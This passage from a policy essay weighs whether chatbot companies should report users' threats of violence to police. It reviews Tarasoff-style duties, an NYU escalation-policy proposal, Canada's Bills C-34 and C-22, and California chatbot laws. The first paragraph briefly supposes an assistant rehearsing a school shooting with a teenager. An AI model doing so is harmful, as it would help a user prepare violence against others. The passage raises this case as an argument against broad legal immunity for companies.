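The danger is real, and therapists who turn away risky patients for fear of *Tarasoff* suits would be a precedent. But Miers and Yeh are writing about suicide, where the person who falls silent is also the person at risk. When a user plans to kill someone else, the potential victim has no say in the conversation, and a report can help the victim in a way that a suicidal user may not want to be helped. Their evidence of benefit is also limited. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide, which is encouraging but doesn't show what would have happened without it. Broad immunity from lawsuits would also protect a company whose assistant rehearses a school shooting with a teenager.

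The NYU Center on Tech Policy tries to avoid both extremes. According to the summary of its report in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, people at the company would review each case and refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities. Companies could decide how to handle talk that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The law would require each company to publish an escalation policy and follow it. The Social Science Research Council adds that companies would have no general duty to monitor, and would be judged on whether they had carried out their policies in good faith.

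This has an advantage over a *Tarasoff* duty, because a company that followed its stated policy would have less reason to report everyone in case a court later disagreed with its judgment. Users could also hold the company to that policy. But a company could satisfy the rule with a vague policy unless the law said how specific it must be. Most people who are unsure whether to disclose would fall in the range where the company has discretion over reporting, so the proposal's value to them would depend on how clearly each company explained how it would use that discretion.

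### Bill C-34 and American state laws

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would not require chatbot companies to report anyone to the police. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says companies would instead have to publish their policies and statistics. However, the bill (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, and what they should hand over.

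The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This threshold is low and does not require imminence or an identifiable target, so it could reach many more users than OpenAI's standard. The Commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression, and might narrow the threshold. The bill would not require companies to search for harmful content, except that they could be made to block uploads of child sexual abuse material.

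The bill does require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure himself or anyone else. The chatbot must immediately direct him to a crisis service where he can reach a human being at that moment. A trained person may well be better than software at talking someone out of violence, but the user has to make the call, and if he closes the window instead, he gets no advice from either. This is close to what Miers and Yeh fear, although the bill does not say that the chatbot must refuse to continue afterward.

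The bill's notice rules partly match Geist's position. Chatbot companies would have to publish guidelines describing how they handle such statements and, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, be open about their reporting thresholds in crisis situations. Social media companies would have to tell the Commission how often they notified the police and in what circumstances, but keep the circumstances out of the public version. They would also be forbidden to mention a police report when telling a user what they had done about his flagged post, whereas Cheon and colleagues recommend telling the user about the report once the danger is over.

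None of this is in force. The House of Commons heritage committee was hearing witnesses on November 19, 2026, and the bill still had to pass both the House and the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital*, 2026). The committee had not finished when the digital rights group OpenMedia testified, Schuler reported on November 24 in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, DLA Piper expects that some provisions may take years to come into force.

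Another Canadian bill, C-22, would let the police demand the identity behind an account when they suspect an offense, instead of requiring them to believe there was one. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group, warns that official responses to Tumbler Ridge may breach the right against unreasonable search. Lior raises a similar constitutional worry about a broad duty in the United States, since a company that chooses to scan messages is in a different constitutional position from one that the state orders to scan them.

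American state legislatures have concentrated on self-harm, suicide and emotional dependence, especially among minors, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. Since January 2026, a California law has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, such as referring them to a crisis line. It does not require reports to the police. A later bill, the PAUSE Act, proposed to cover threats against other people as well. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, if a user made a credible statement of intent to harm themselves or someone else, the chatbot would have to display a warning that encouraged them to seek human support and gave the crisis line's number.
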